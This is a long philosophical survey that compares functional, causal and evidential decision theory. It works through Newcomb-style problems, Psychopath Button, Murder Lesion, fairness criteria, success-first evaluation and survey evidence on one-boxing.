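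An FDT agent still has to know what counts as modelling her. A predictor who relies on her past choices is a difficult case, because those choices came from the same procedure but in response to different inputs. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that her procedure gives a different output for one problem should hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If she does, her past choices and the prediction stay the same, so she takes both boxes. If she doesn't, the prediction may change, and she may take only one. But Schwarz warns that FDT could then sometimes recommend an act in one problem because a different act is advantageous in another. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether she should hold the other outputs fixed.

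Bentham's Bulldog thinks the same uncertainty extends to the original problem, because hardly any predictor runs exactly the same procedure as the agent. The essay says there is no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's slightly different procedure would also return something different if the agent's, impossibly, did. On this view, FDT recommends nothing unless the predictor simulates the agent exactly. That standard is stricter than the one we use in ordinary reasoning. We can often say that a good scale model of a bridge would have collapsed if the bridge had been weaker in a certain way, because the builder copied the bridge. But this is a judgement about how the model came to resemble the bridge, and FDT's formula has no rule for making it.

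### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also describes a series of cases with no obvious line between correlation and prediction. In the first, a physical process, such as a lesion, makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. In the next, someone sees that the lesion will make the agent take one box and puts the money in box B. If this onlooker counts as a predictor, FDT recommends one-boxing. But the onlooker might only half understand what he is doing, or not understand it at all. MacAskill also imagines making the lesion gradually more complicated until it resembles someone making predictions. He finds it implausible that a tiny physical change in such a series should reverse what it is rational to do.

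Whether there is an objectionable jump depends on whether subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the amount by which the output "one box" raises the chance of a full box, compared with the output "two boxes". One-boxing is better by

d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If d falls smoothly from 0.98 for a good predictor to 0 for a lesion, the advantage of one-boxing falls smoothly too. The verdict changes at d = 0.001, where the two options are equally good, so the choice matters little near that point. EDT's verdict changes in the same way when the predictor's accuracy drops to 50.05%, and nobody thinks this discredits EDT. But if each process either counts as a predictor or doesn't, a tiny physical change could take one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better.

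Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor's errors weaken the dependence without removing it, which suggests that dependence comes in degrees. But they measure the weakening by the error rate, and a lesion can be as accurate as a predictor. MacAskill's series requires a measure of d that isn't based on accuracy alone.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the verdict can switch more than once as the predictor changes. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who relies on nationality, and usually against a shrewd judge of character too. She takes one box against a predictor that fully simulates her. If she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box when simulated and two when real.

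### Calculators with reversed signs

MacAskill's last objection is that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may compute a different function, the negative of each answer, or it may compute the same function in a country where people write positive numbers with a minus sign. MacAskill thinks which function it computes depends entirely on how we interpret the symbols. If so, whether Newcomb's predictor has run the agent's procedure also depends on interpretation, and so does what the agent should do.

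*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes to stop asking whether the functions are the same. Let f be the agent's function and g the function of some process elsewhere. They match if a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs turns one into the other:

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

For the calculators, φ keeps the inputs the same and swaps the signs of the outputs, so they match regardless of what their makers intended. A "pragmatic" FDT agent first works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility. She then looks for processes that probably match her own, using ordinary evidence such as shared code or repeated testing. If acting on a match has higher expected utility than the CDT option, she acts on it; otherwise, she follows CDT.

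A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggested a similar test, which counts two programs as relevantly the same if knowing what one returns helps you work out what the other returns. The reader imagines twins written in two programming languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. Each twin can prove that translating a program never changes its behaviour, so she can infer that if she cooperates, the other does too.

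These answers handle the calculators well. If a predictor's simulation displays "two boxes" to mean "one box", and she knows how to read the display, she will still fill the box for one-boxers. The agent cares which choice leads to a full box, and relabelling the display doesn't change which choice that is.

MacAskill's other example is more troublesome. On many accounts of computation, a complicated physical process carries out many computations, because its states can be mapped onto those of many different computations. If some part of the US economy matched an FDT agent's procedure, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. The pragmatic essay answers that nobody has found such a match or given a reason to expect one. The reader's test suggests a better answer. Someone could construct the mapping only by already knowing what both the agent and the economy do, so it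 wouldn't help anyone infer one from the other.

The pragmatic rule has its own problem, because its advice depends on what the agent expects to do. Suppose she expects to take one box, and so is 99% sure that box B is full. CDT then values taking both boxes at $991,000, while acting on the match with the predictor has an expected value of $990,000. Taken literally, the rule is to follow CDT and take both. But once she expects to take both, CDT values doing so at only $11,000, and the rule is to take one. The advice keeps changing, as it does for a CDT agent in the Death in Damascus problem. The obvious fix is to calculate what the CDT option would earn if the match is real, but then her baseline already depends on the match.

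### Psychopath Button

FDT's answer to a case devised by the philosopher Andy Egan depends on which of two reasonable-looking graphs is used. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would much prefer a world without them, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and you would far rather live among psychopaths than die. Most people think you shouldn't press it.

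Soares and Levinstein say there are "a variety of options" for modelling the case. They prefer to treat a psychopath as someone who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. What you would do depends on your decision procedure, so whether you are a psychopath depends on it too:

```
Output of procedure → Psychopath → Payoff
Output of procedure → Act → Payoff
```

In a footnote they mention another model, in which psychopathy doesn't depend on the procedure but partly controls what you do:

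```
Output of procedure → Act → Payoff
Psychopath → Act
Psychopath → Payoff
```

They give no payoffs. Suppose that pressing the button is worth +10 if you survive and −100 if you die, and that not pressing is worth 0. Suppose also that 5% of people are psychopaths, but 95% of those who press are. Under the first model, the output "press" makes you 95% likely to be a psychopath:

Pressing: 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5

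Under the second, your chance of being one stays at 5%:

Pressing: 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = +4.5

An FDT agent does not press the button under the first model but presses it under the second. If the condition sometimes overrides her procedure, her output matters less, but the same output is still better. Under the second model, she would refrain only if more than one person in eleven were a psychopath. EDT recommends not pressing under either model, since the statistics are the same.

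The first model is plausible if "psychopath" describes how a person is disposed to behave, but the second seems more accurate if it names a brain condition that people have from birth. So FDT gives the popular answer only on one view of what psychopathy is. Facts about psychopathy ought to matter, but the popular answer doesn't seem to depend on which view is right. Soares and Levinstein chose the model that agrees with the popular answer.

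### Murder Lesion

Joyce's Murder Lesion has a similar structure, but Soares and Levinstein use the second kind of model for it. You are aiming a gun at a despot named Alfred. Killing him would improve life in your country, which you value at +10. If you shoot and miss, he will make life much worse, which you value at −30. You value not shooting at 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit.

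In a group of 100 people, 16 of the 24 shooters have the lesion. EDT therefore values shooting at −16.7 and recommends against it. A CDT agent finds shooting attractive until she expects to do it, and deliberation comes to rest when she thinks she has a 25% chance of having the lesion. Soares and Levinstein say that she then shoots a quarter of the time and that this is a mistake. (On Joyce's figures it would be about 32% of the time. It approaches 25% as the correlation becomes perfect.)

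Soares and Levinstein argue that an FDT agent can't use CDT's graph with her procedure in place of her act, which would give her the same trouble. The graph has an arrow from the lesion to the behaviour it causes, but a lesion can't change what a fixed function returns for a fixed input. It has to affect her behaviour in some other way, which Joyce's story doesn't specify.

They fill in the gap as follows. Everyone is born with one of two programs. The first shoots automatically with probability y, and the second refrains automatically with probability y. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT recommends. A person with the lesion has the first program with probability x, and a person without it has the second with probability x. FDT's output matters only when the program follows it, so the output "shoot" is worth

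(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

This is positive unless y is 1, so FDT recommends shooting. Soares and Levinstein think that recommendation is correct, because when FDT controls the act, the lesion has no further influence on it.

However, the model doesn't quite fit Joyce's story. If FDT's output is "refrain", setting y at 0.9 and x at 8/9 gives exactly his rates of 80% and 10%. If the output is "shoot", the same settings give 90% and 20%, and no values of x and y produce Joyce's figures. So if a population of such agents followed FDT's advice, the statistics in the problem would be false. Yudkowsky and Soares made much the same objection to the smoking lesion in defence of EDT.

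Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that other details could make this a different problem with a different solution, although they know of none that would count against FDT. If the graph had an arrow from the procedure to the lesion, like the one they draw to psychopathy, FDT would value shooting at −16.7 and recommend against it. They have a sensible reason for leaving that arrow out, since a lesion is a physical injury and not a pattern of behaviour. But that reason comes from their understanding of lesions and psychopaths, not from FDT's formula, which can be applied to either graph.

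### Learning the graph

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026), an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, proposes a way to derive the graph. Statisticians can often work out parts of a causal graph by checking which correlations disappear once they control for other variables. The essay suggests doing the same for logical facts.

An agent who already knows the facts has no uncertainty from which to calculate correlations. The essay considers letting her return to what she believed before she knew them. She might do this by consulting the earlier estimates of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Another idea is to measure how much an argument for one fact helps in constructing an argument for another. This would work even for facts she already knows.

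The essay also finds that a graph isn't enough to make an agent pay the driver in Parfit's desert. She pays only if she ignores the fact that she is already in the city when she imagines her procedure returning "don't pay", because being there depends on her output. The choice of whether to ignore such an observation never comes up in CDT, since an agent can't yet have observed the effects of her act.

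The proposed version of FDT still relies on intuition at one step, and the essay calls the smoking lesion "extremely confusing" and leaves it unresolved. Different graphs can also fit the same correlations, as the essay accepts. In Psychopath Button, for example, both of the graphs above fit the fact that nearly everyone who presses is a psychopath. According to the essay, a much richer model of the world should usually make it possible to tell such graphs apart. Without one, an FDT agent has to decide for herself whether psychopathy depends on her procedure before she can use the theory to decide whether to press.

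## What it means for one theory to do better than another

FDT gives definite advice if its defenders have drawn their graphs correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for the theory is that agents who follow it get more of what they want. They rank theories by "utility achieved", the utility an agent can expect on average if she faces the same problem repeatedly. On this measure, someone about to face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion does best by taking one box and smoking. She could do that by following EDT in the first problem and CDT in the second, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that having to switch counts against both theories.

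### Three ways to keep score

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill collects passages from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper to show that they mean different things by getting more utility. They might mean the payoff of an act in the situation the agent is in, or the average payoff of the agents who follow a theory, including those who avoid a bad situation because they follow it. Or they might mean the payoff of being built to follow the theory, which an engineer designing an agent would want to know.

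These measures rank the theories differently in the mechanical blackmail problem, where the demand is $1,000, exposure costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of agents who would refuse to pay.

| Measure | CDT or EDT agent, who pays | FDT agent, who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss once the demand has arrived | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss of all agents of this kind | $1,000 | $900 |
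| Average loss if an engineer builds the agent before the forecast | $1,000 | $900 |
| Loss if an engineer takes a known payer and sets its theory after the forecast | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the last row, the blackmailer has already studied a payer and started his program. If an engineer then converts the payer to FDT, the agent will refuse to stop the program.

Schwarz prefers a measure like the one in the first row. He would compare how well the theories do in many different problems, without asking how the agent got into them. Selfish CDT agents generally win by this test, including in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where taking both boxes is worth another $1,000 whether the second box is full or empty. Schwarz admits he can't prove his test is the right one. It is hardly neutral, since CDT too compares acts by holding the agent's situation fixed.

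In his reply to MacAskill, Abram Demski judges a policy by its expected utility under the beliefs the agent had before she observed anything. Updateless decision theory maximises this quantity, so we should expect it to do well by Demski's standard, just as we should expect CDT to do well by Schwarz's.

Schwarz accepts that the engineer's measure, which looks more independent, makes sense. But the best design depends on the world the agent will live in. If somebody plans to offer only bad options to FDT agents, an engineer would be wise not to build one.

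CDT can do badly by this measure too. A reader of Schwarz's blog imagined three identical autopilots that control a plane by majority vote. Each knows that the other two will agree and can outvote it, so CDT gives it no reason to prefer the command that keeps the plane on course. Schwarz agreed that EDT gives the intuitive answer here and CDT doesn't, and said he wasn't sure that engineers should program every system to follow CDT. The reader also suspected that an FDT autopilot would crash, because it might reason about instrument readings other than its actual ones.

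### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long used average payoffs to taunt two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Both groups want only money, know the same facts and are equally intelligent, they argue, yet one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. If the groups differ only in how they decide, the one-boxers must be deciding better. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a milder version from the philosopher Christopher Meacham, who says that if we expect the followers of one theory to be generally richer than the followers of another, this seems to be a "prima facie reason" to prefer the first theory.

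Causal theorists answer that the groups also differ in what they have to choose from. In James Joyce's version of the problem, which Greene reproduces, a rich psychologist offers you a $1,000 bill on Monday. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Whatever is in the account, refusing the bill leaves you $1,000 poorer than accepting it. People who refuse usually have the $1,000,000, but their refusal didn't put it there. Causal theorists conclude that the psychologist has chosen to reward irrationality, and that a rational person can't be blamed for missing out on the $1,000,000.

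Greene thinks the phrase "rewarding irrationality" is misleading, because the psychologist pays anyone he expects to refuse, regardless of their reasons or whether they are rational. Greene advises causal theorists to accept that rational people end up worse off in this case, without playing it down.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. They imagine a rule of picking whichever act comes first alphabetically. The rule usually gives poor results, but a predictor could reward only the people who follow it and punish everybody else. Causal theorists can say that Newcomb's problem similarly favours EDT and FDT.

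Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we already know the alphabetical rule is bad from its other advice, and that EDT is bad from its advice about smoking. A critic who dismissed a new theory's success in this way would have to assume that the theory is irrational, which is the question at issue. They also point out that the alphabetical predictor looks at how people decide, while Newcomb's predictor considers only what they will do. Someone who has never heard of FDT can get the million if she reliably takes one box.

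The first answer defends FDT only if the rest of FDT's advice is sound. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb in it, and anyone who thinks that is plainly irrational has the same kind of independent evidence against FDT that the smoking lesion provides against EDT.

### Fair problems

The second answer leads Yudkowsky and Soares to the idea of a fair problem. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Her behaviour has to include what she would do in situations that may never arise, or the blackmail problem wouldn't qualify. They accept that no theory does best everywhere, since a mind reader could give people a million dollars for following EDT. But they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. They hope that someone will make the definition of a fair problem precise.

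Schwarz objects that people who interpret "depends" differently will disagree about which problems are fair. A defender of FDT thinks that the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's choice, so the problem is fair. A causal theorist thinks that the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, so the problem is unfair. An evidentialist could say that an outcome depends on an act whenever the act is evidence for it. The chocolate problem would then be fair, and the abstainers, who averaged −12.8 against the eaters' −34.3, would have made the better choice. Schwarz concludes that FDT's defenders have no independent standard by which FDT always does best in fair problems.

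Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that their definition of a fair problem doesn't handle well. Somebody has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories might win. The rules refer only to what people do, so the game seems to fit the definition, but it is obviously rigged against Fiona. They would compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from his own copy. They have no general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, and they aren't sure that a match always exists.

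The usual twin prisoner's dilemma already makes this conversion, because it gives each player her own twin. FDT players get $1,000,000 each and CDT players get $1,000. Suppose instead that everyone plays against the same FDT agent, who believes each opponent is her twin and cooperates. An FDT player still gets $1,000,000, but a CDT player defects and gets $1,001,000.

### Procreation

Schwarz's example of a problem where FDT agents do worse also involves another follower of FDT. You are deciding whether to have a child. You are sure that having one would make you miserable, though you would rather live miserably than never have existed. You also have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having a child, there is a good chance that you wouldn't exist.

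Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 80 and never existing 0, and that the output "no child" would give you an even chance of never having existed. FDT then compares

Child: 80

No child: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

An FDT agent has the child and lives miserably. A CDT agent reasons that she exists whatever she does now, so she remains childless and has a life worth 100.

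One of Schwarz's readers complained that the two agents face different problems. The CDT agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while the FDT agent in effect chooses between a miserable life and none. The complaint is fair under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the CDT agent exists only because her father followed FDT, which recommended having a child, and nothing she does or would do affects that.

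We could make the problem fair by giving each agent a father who followed the same theory as she does. CDT fathers would then have no children, so the output "no child" would be worth 0 to a CDT agent, while an FDT agent who has the child would get 80. But the ranking again depends on the measure, because any CDT agents born by accident would remain childless and have better lives than the FDT agents.

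Another reader thought the story was impossible, because your father would have had no reason to accept a miserable life unless his own existence had also depended on the choice, and the same goes for his father. Schwarz replied that the story requires only that you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice. Some defenders of FDT accept the verdict. A participant in the discussion of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* says that winning agents refuse blackmail and have the child.

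### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* gives a simpler example in which CDT agents do better. You again see a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque one. This time a demon has tried to find out what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it concluded that you would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in this problem, including FDT agents. If the demon is right, people who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would take two leave with $1,001,000.

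Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded such cases. They say that any theory can be made to do badly if a problem can punish agents for what they would do in a different one. Schwarz sees no relevant difference, since the original predictor also favours people with a particular disposition. A defender of FDT would reply that in Newcomb's problem, the million depends on the choice the agent is making now. A causal theorist denies this, and thinks the agent can do nothing about the million in either problem. So the definition of fairness will persuade only people who already accept FDT's view of prediction.

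The LessWrong essay *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* tries to defend the exclusion without relying on that view. It argues that we can invent an opposite for every problem like Newcomb's Revenge. In "Newcomb's Apology", the million goes to people who would take only one box in the original problem, so FDT agents get $1,001,000 and CDT agents get $1,000. If the two new problems carry equal weight, they cancel out, and only the original problem separates the theories.

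But we could just as easily set Newcomb's Revenge against the original problem. If an agent faces each of them once, and both predictors are right 99% of the time, the expected totals are

One-boxer: $990,000 + $11,000 = $1,001,000

Two-boxer: $11,000 + $991,000 = $1,002,000

The chances of winning the million balance out, and the two-boxer is $1,000 ahead because she always takes the transparent box. To favour the one-boxer, we need a reason to think that problems like the original are more common. One of Schwarz's readers argues that people often trust others because of their character, and that hardly anyone sets out to punish the trustworthy. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity and reputation, which makes real situations less like Newcomb's problem.

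An FDT agent who knew how common each problem was could adjust her choices. The LessWrong essay points out that if she expected to meet the vengeful demon, her output for the original problem would also affect what the demon put in the box. She might then take both boxes in the original problem. This makes FDT harder to exploit, but it also makes FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem depend on which other predictors the agent thinks she might meet.

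### Testing theories like medicines

Preston Greene defends what he calls success-first decision theories and thinks we should evaluate them the way a pharmacist evaluates treatments. The pharmacist varies the treatment, keeps everything else the same, and sees how the patients do. Decision theorists can do this in thought experiments by working out the average results from the description of a problem.

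Anyone comparing decision theories in Newcomb's problem first has to decide what to vary. If they vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes produces $1,000 more. If they vary the theory people follow, starting before the predictor studies them, theories that recommend taking one box produce far more money. Greene concludes that the dispute about Newcomb's problem is about which of these to vary. In the smoking lesion problem, varying either one doesn't change whether a smoker has the lesion, so both tests support smoking. EDT agents do well in the original Newcomb's problem but poorly when the boxes are transparent, so Greene doesn't think their wealth vindicates EDT.

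Greene would vary the decision theory that the agent follows. Lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, but he finds it odd to say that rationality can too. His test therefore assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited power to calculate. It also requires that rewards and punishments make no essential reference to the agent's theory. We learn nothing about CDT from a demon who kills CDT agents, just as poisoning every patient who receives a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is useless.

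This condition is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of fairness. Newcomb's Revenge satisfies it because the demon responds to what people would do, not to their theory. CDT therefore does better there by Greene's test. Greene can accept this, since he suspects that no theory does best in every suitable test. He says the rational act in a problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best in it. In Newcomb's Revenge, that means taking both boxes, which FDT also recommends.

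Greene also limits the test to what adopting a theory can cause. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't have influenced it, and Greene doesn't think the case tests the agent's rationality. An FDT agent would still take one box in that case if the forecast came from a good enough model of the agent. So Greene's argument supports something like FDT in the ordinary problem but not FDT's claim that dependence needn't be causal.

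A causal theorist can accept all of Greene's results and still say that the relevant test is the one that varies the act, because the person in front of the boxes has to choose an act. Greene chooses the other test mainly on the grounds that rationality shouldn't be a handicap, but two-boxers dispute this.

### Judging acts and judging dispositions

MacAskill uses chess to explain why both tests might be useful. The winner is whoever checkmates the other player's king, but someone trying to win needs different guidance, such as advice not to bring the queen out too early. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish a criterion of right action from a procedure for making decisions. He regards CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly praise FDT as a procedure to follow, so MacAskill finds it odd that they present the three as rivals.

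MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to hide books about the correct theory from her for fear that she would believe them and do worse. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope to hear that she followed EDT. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. And nobody's brain can spend all day doing the calculations that any of these theories requires, so the best procedure would consist mostly of rules of thumb.

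The gene example shows a weakness in the argument about the daughter. Her following EDT would be good news about her genes, but teaching her EDT wouldn't change them. Someone who rejects EDT shouldn't judge a theory by how good the news would be if somebody followed it. A parent would do better to ask which theory to teach.

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog made the same distinction between acts and dispositions in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay says that decision theory is about which acts are rational, and that it's a separate question which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. It also says that FDT does badly in the actual world, because philosophers will think you silly for accepting it. LessWrong readers voted the essay down to −13 points.

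Several readers answered the author's arguments about success. One said that for any theory, you can imagine a world that rewards everyone who rejects it. Another disputed the claim that EDT agents do better in the smoking lesion problem because fewer of them smoke, arguing that a whole population of EDT agents would get cancer just as often as a population of smokers and would miss the pleasure of smoking. A third said that the author was welcome to "define your way to victory" by excluding dispositions from decision theory.

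In one problem, an employer won't hire a CDT agent because she would steal from him. FDT's defenders say she should have decided to follow FDT, which would have made her trustworthy. A participant on the causal side asked a good question in response. If she can bind herself like that, why can't she bind herself in some other way and remain a causal theorist? FDT's defenders can answer that an FDT agent needs no advance warning, but this matters only if the CDT agent hasn't already had the chance to bind herself.

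*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, another reply to the essay, describes the standoff this way: "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". A branch here is one way events might turn out. The author doesn't think the word "rational" settles which side is right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who also sees much of the disagreement as being about language and which questions are interesting.

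The two sides give different advice to someone holding a blackmail letter, so their dispute isn't only verbal. A reader of Elias Schmied's blog suggested that the best algorithm to choose needn't produce the rational act, just as the best moral rules may sometimes require an act that doesn't have the best consequences. Schmied replied that FDT's defenders make the stranger claim that the act this algorithm produces is itself correct, and he said he agrees with them.

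That claim needs the premise that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. David Gauthier, one of the philosophers whose work anticipated FDT, defended this premise in 1986. By 1993, according to Greene, he had retreated to the narrower principle that an agent should carry out a plan only if she ends up better off than if she had never adopted it. Under this principle, the hitchhiker should pay the driver, but the blackmail victim should give in.

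## Is agreement across the problems evidence for the theory?

Gauthier's narrower principle recommends the same choice as FDT in the hitchhiker problem but the opposite choice in the blackmail problem. FDT's defenders would count that against the principle, because much of their case is that FDT chooses well in all the test problems. The table lists the main ones, sorted by which of the older theories disagrees with FDT. EDT here means the standard theory, without the tickle defence or a ratification requirement, and the FDT column uses the graphs the theory's authors prefer.

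| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT | Who differs from FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate and headaches; smoking lesion | Abstain | Indulge | Indulge | EDT |
| Termite letter; John's red light | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay | EDT |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box | CDT |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | CDT |
| Death in Damascus, with a $1 fare | Stay | Either city | Stay | CDT |
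| Random Coin | Buy the coin | Pick a city | Buy the coin | CDT |
| Death on Olympus | Climb | Pick a city | Climb | CDT |
| Psychopath Button | Don't press | No stable choice | Don't press | CDT |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Both |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay | Both |
| Transparent boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | Both |
| Bomb | Right | Right | Left | Both |
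| Procreation | No child | No child | Child | Both |
| Murder Lesion | Don't shoot | No stable choice | Shoot | Both |

Only EDT disagrees with FDT when an act is merely a sign of something the agent can't affect. CDT is usually the only one to disagree when somebody has predicted or copied the agent's decision. In most of the problems where both disagree with FDT, the agent has already seen something that depended on how she would respond to it, such as a demand, a full box or a bomb.

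The argument from the table to the theory runs:

1. The choices in the FDT column are the right ones.
2. FDT makes all of them by one rule.
3. No rival theory does.
4. So FDT is probably correct.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that "one simple and coherent decision rule" outperforms CDT in Newcomb's problem, EDT in the smoking lesion problem, and both in the hitchhiker problem. They point out that philosophers have long known that an agent could outdo both older theories, and they claim to add a single rule for doing so.

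### Are these the right choices?

Soares and Levinstein treat judgements about cases much as a scientist treats observations. They say that problems with less disputed answers than Newcomb's "provide probative data" for choosing between theories. But they don't accept every judgement. They admit some readers will be tempted to pay the termite predictor, and hope the temptation will fade once those readers see how FDT handles the case.

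A respectable method called reflective equilibrium allows this. Nelson Goodman described it for logic, and John Rawls named it and applied it to ethics. The method is to adjust general principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit, so a good theory can correct a judgement. But if a reader is persuaded by FDT not to pay, she can't then count her new judgement as further evidence for FDT.

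Newcomb's problem still divides philosophers. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 1,071 philosophers answered the question about it, and another 714 skipped it or didn't know the problem well enough. Of those who answered, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39% taking two. The rest were undecided or had some other view. Among the 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two.

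These figures make it hard to treat one-boxing as an agreed fact that a theory has to explain. They aren't strong evidence for two-boxing either, since many specialists may take both boxes because they already accept CDT. Philosophers also disagree about intuition-based philosophy. In the same survey, about half of those who answered a question about methods counted it among the most useful, and 29% rejected it.

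Earlier evidence suggested that most people outside philosophy would choose one box. In 1974, 74% of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in an answer did so, as did 17 of the 19 people in a 1979 experiment and 65% of the 40 people whom psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested in 1992.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer experiments with very different results. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine that has never been wrong in two million predictions has already put $1 million in their bank account if it predicted they would refuse. In the first experiment, 84.8% of 99 people refused the $1,000, which amounts to taking one box. In the second, only 33.7% of 92 refused.

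Three things had changed. In the second version of the story, the machine collects information about people before they arrive. Participants came from a different recruitment website. The comprehension questions now included cases in which the machine is wrong, whereas those in the first experiment covered only cases in which it is right. The paper gives most weight to the change in questions. It suggests that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal link until something reminds them that their choice doesn't affect whether the money is there.

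Because the experiments made three changes at once, they can't show which one mattered. Each also excluded about 71% of its participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. But if the questions did matter, these answers are poor evidence for either side. Someone who thinks only about the cases where the machine is right sees the problem much as an EDT or FDT agent does, while someone who goes through all four combinations of choice and prediction is looking at the table that causal theorists use to make their argument.

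A stable preference for one box wouldn't favour FDT over EDT, which also recommends it. The philosopher Dilip Ninan, whose argument the paper discusses, points out that people drawn to one box don't feel the same pull in medical cases such as the smoking lesion. FDT recommends that combination, but Ninan offers a different explanation, that people may give a small probability to their choice really affecting what is in the box. With the usual sums of money, a probability above 0.1% is enough for CDT to recommend one box, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. But people don't suspect that choosing to smoke affects whether they have the lesion. So CDT can explain both judgements if people don't quite believe the story.

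Framing also affects the judgements FDT has to rely on most. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the common verdict on the transparent boxes because people give the opposite verdict on the hitchhiker, a problem with the same structure. If intuitions about that structure deserve little trust, FDT's agreement with them on the hitchhiker is only weak evidence for the theory.

### Can CDT be excused?

Some philosophers think a theory can recommend a choice that looks disastrous without being at fault. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne describe a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, making infinitely many offers in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off with one more, so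 both CDT and EDT recommend accepting every time. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after ten pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

The three philosophers conclude that Eve gets into trouble because she can't bind herself, not because of her decision theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the general idea the Binding Principle. It holds that an odd result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't commit in advance.

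The principle would excuse most of the choices for which FDT's defenders criticise CDT. A CDT agent who could bind herself before the forecast would commit to taking one box, refusing the blackmailer, paying the driver, buying the coin and climbing Olympus. An EDT agent would commit to ignoring the termite letter. The twin prisoner's dilemma is an exception, because a CDT agent who binds herself to cooperate doesn't thereby bind her twin.

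Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it to an older excuse involving mixed acts, in which an agent leaves her choice to a random device, and thinks it fails for similar reasons. He seems right to reject it, because people often have to choose without having had the chance to commit themselves, and they need a theory for those occasions too. But rejecting the principle doesn't establish that the choice made by an agent who binds herself is also right for an agent who never did.

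### Judging the choices by their results

FDT's defenders could stop appealing to intuitions and define the right choice as the one whose followers do best on average, measured from before anyone makes a forecast. They could then calculate most of the entries in the FDT column.

The table then adds much less to the argument, because each new problem applies the same standard again without giving a further reason to adopt it. Anyone who accepts the standard will accept the results, and anyone who rejects it for blackmail will also reject it for the transparent boxes. The number of problems can matter only if people judge at least some of them without relying on that standard, and those judgements change with framing or divide philosophers.

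### Who built the problems

FDT's developers and their colleagues built the termite letter, mechanical blackmail and Death on Olympus, but many of the other problems come from people with no interest in helping FDT. Price described the chocolate case while defending EDT, and Ahmed, another evidentialist, devised the problem behind Random Coin. Gibbard and Harper, who support CDT, introduced Death in Damascus. As Greene notes, they also discussed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent learns what is in the opaque box before deciding about the $1,000.

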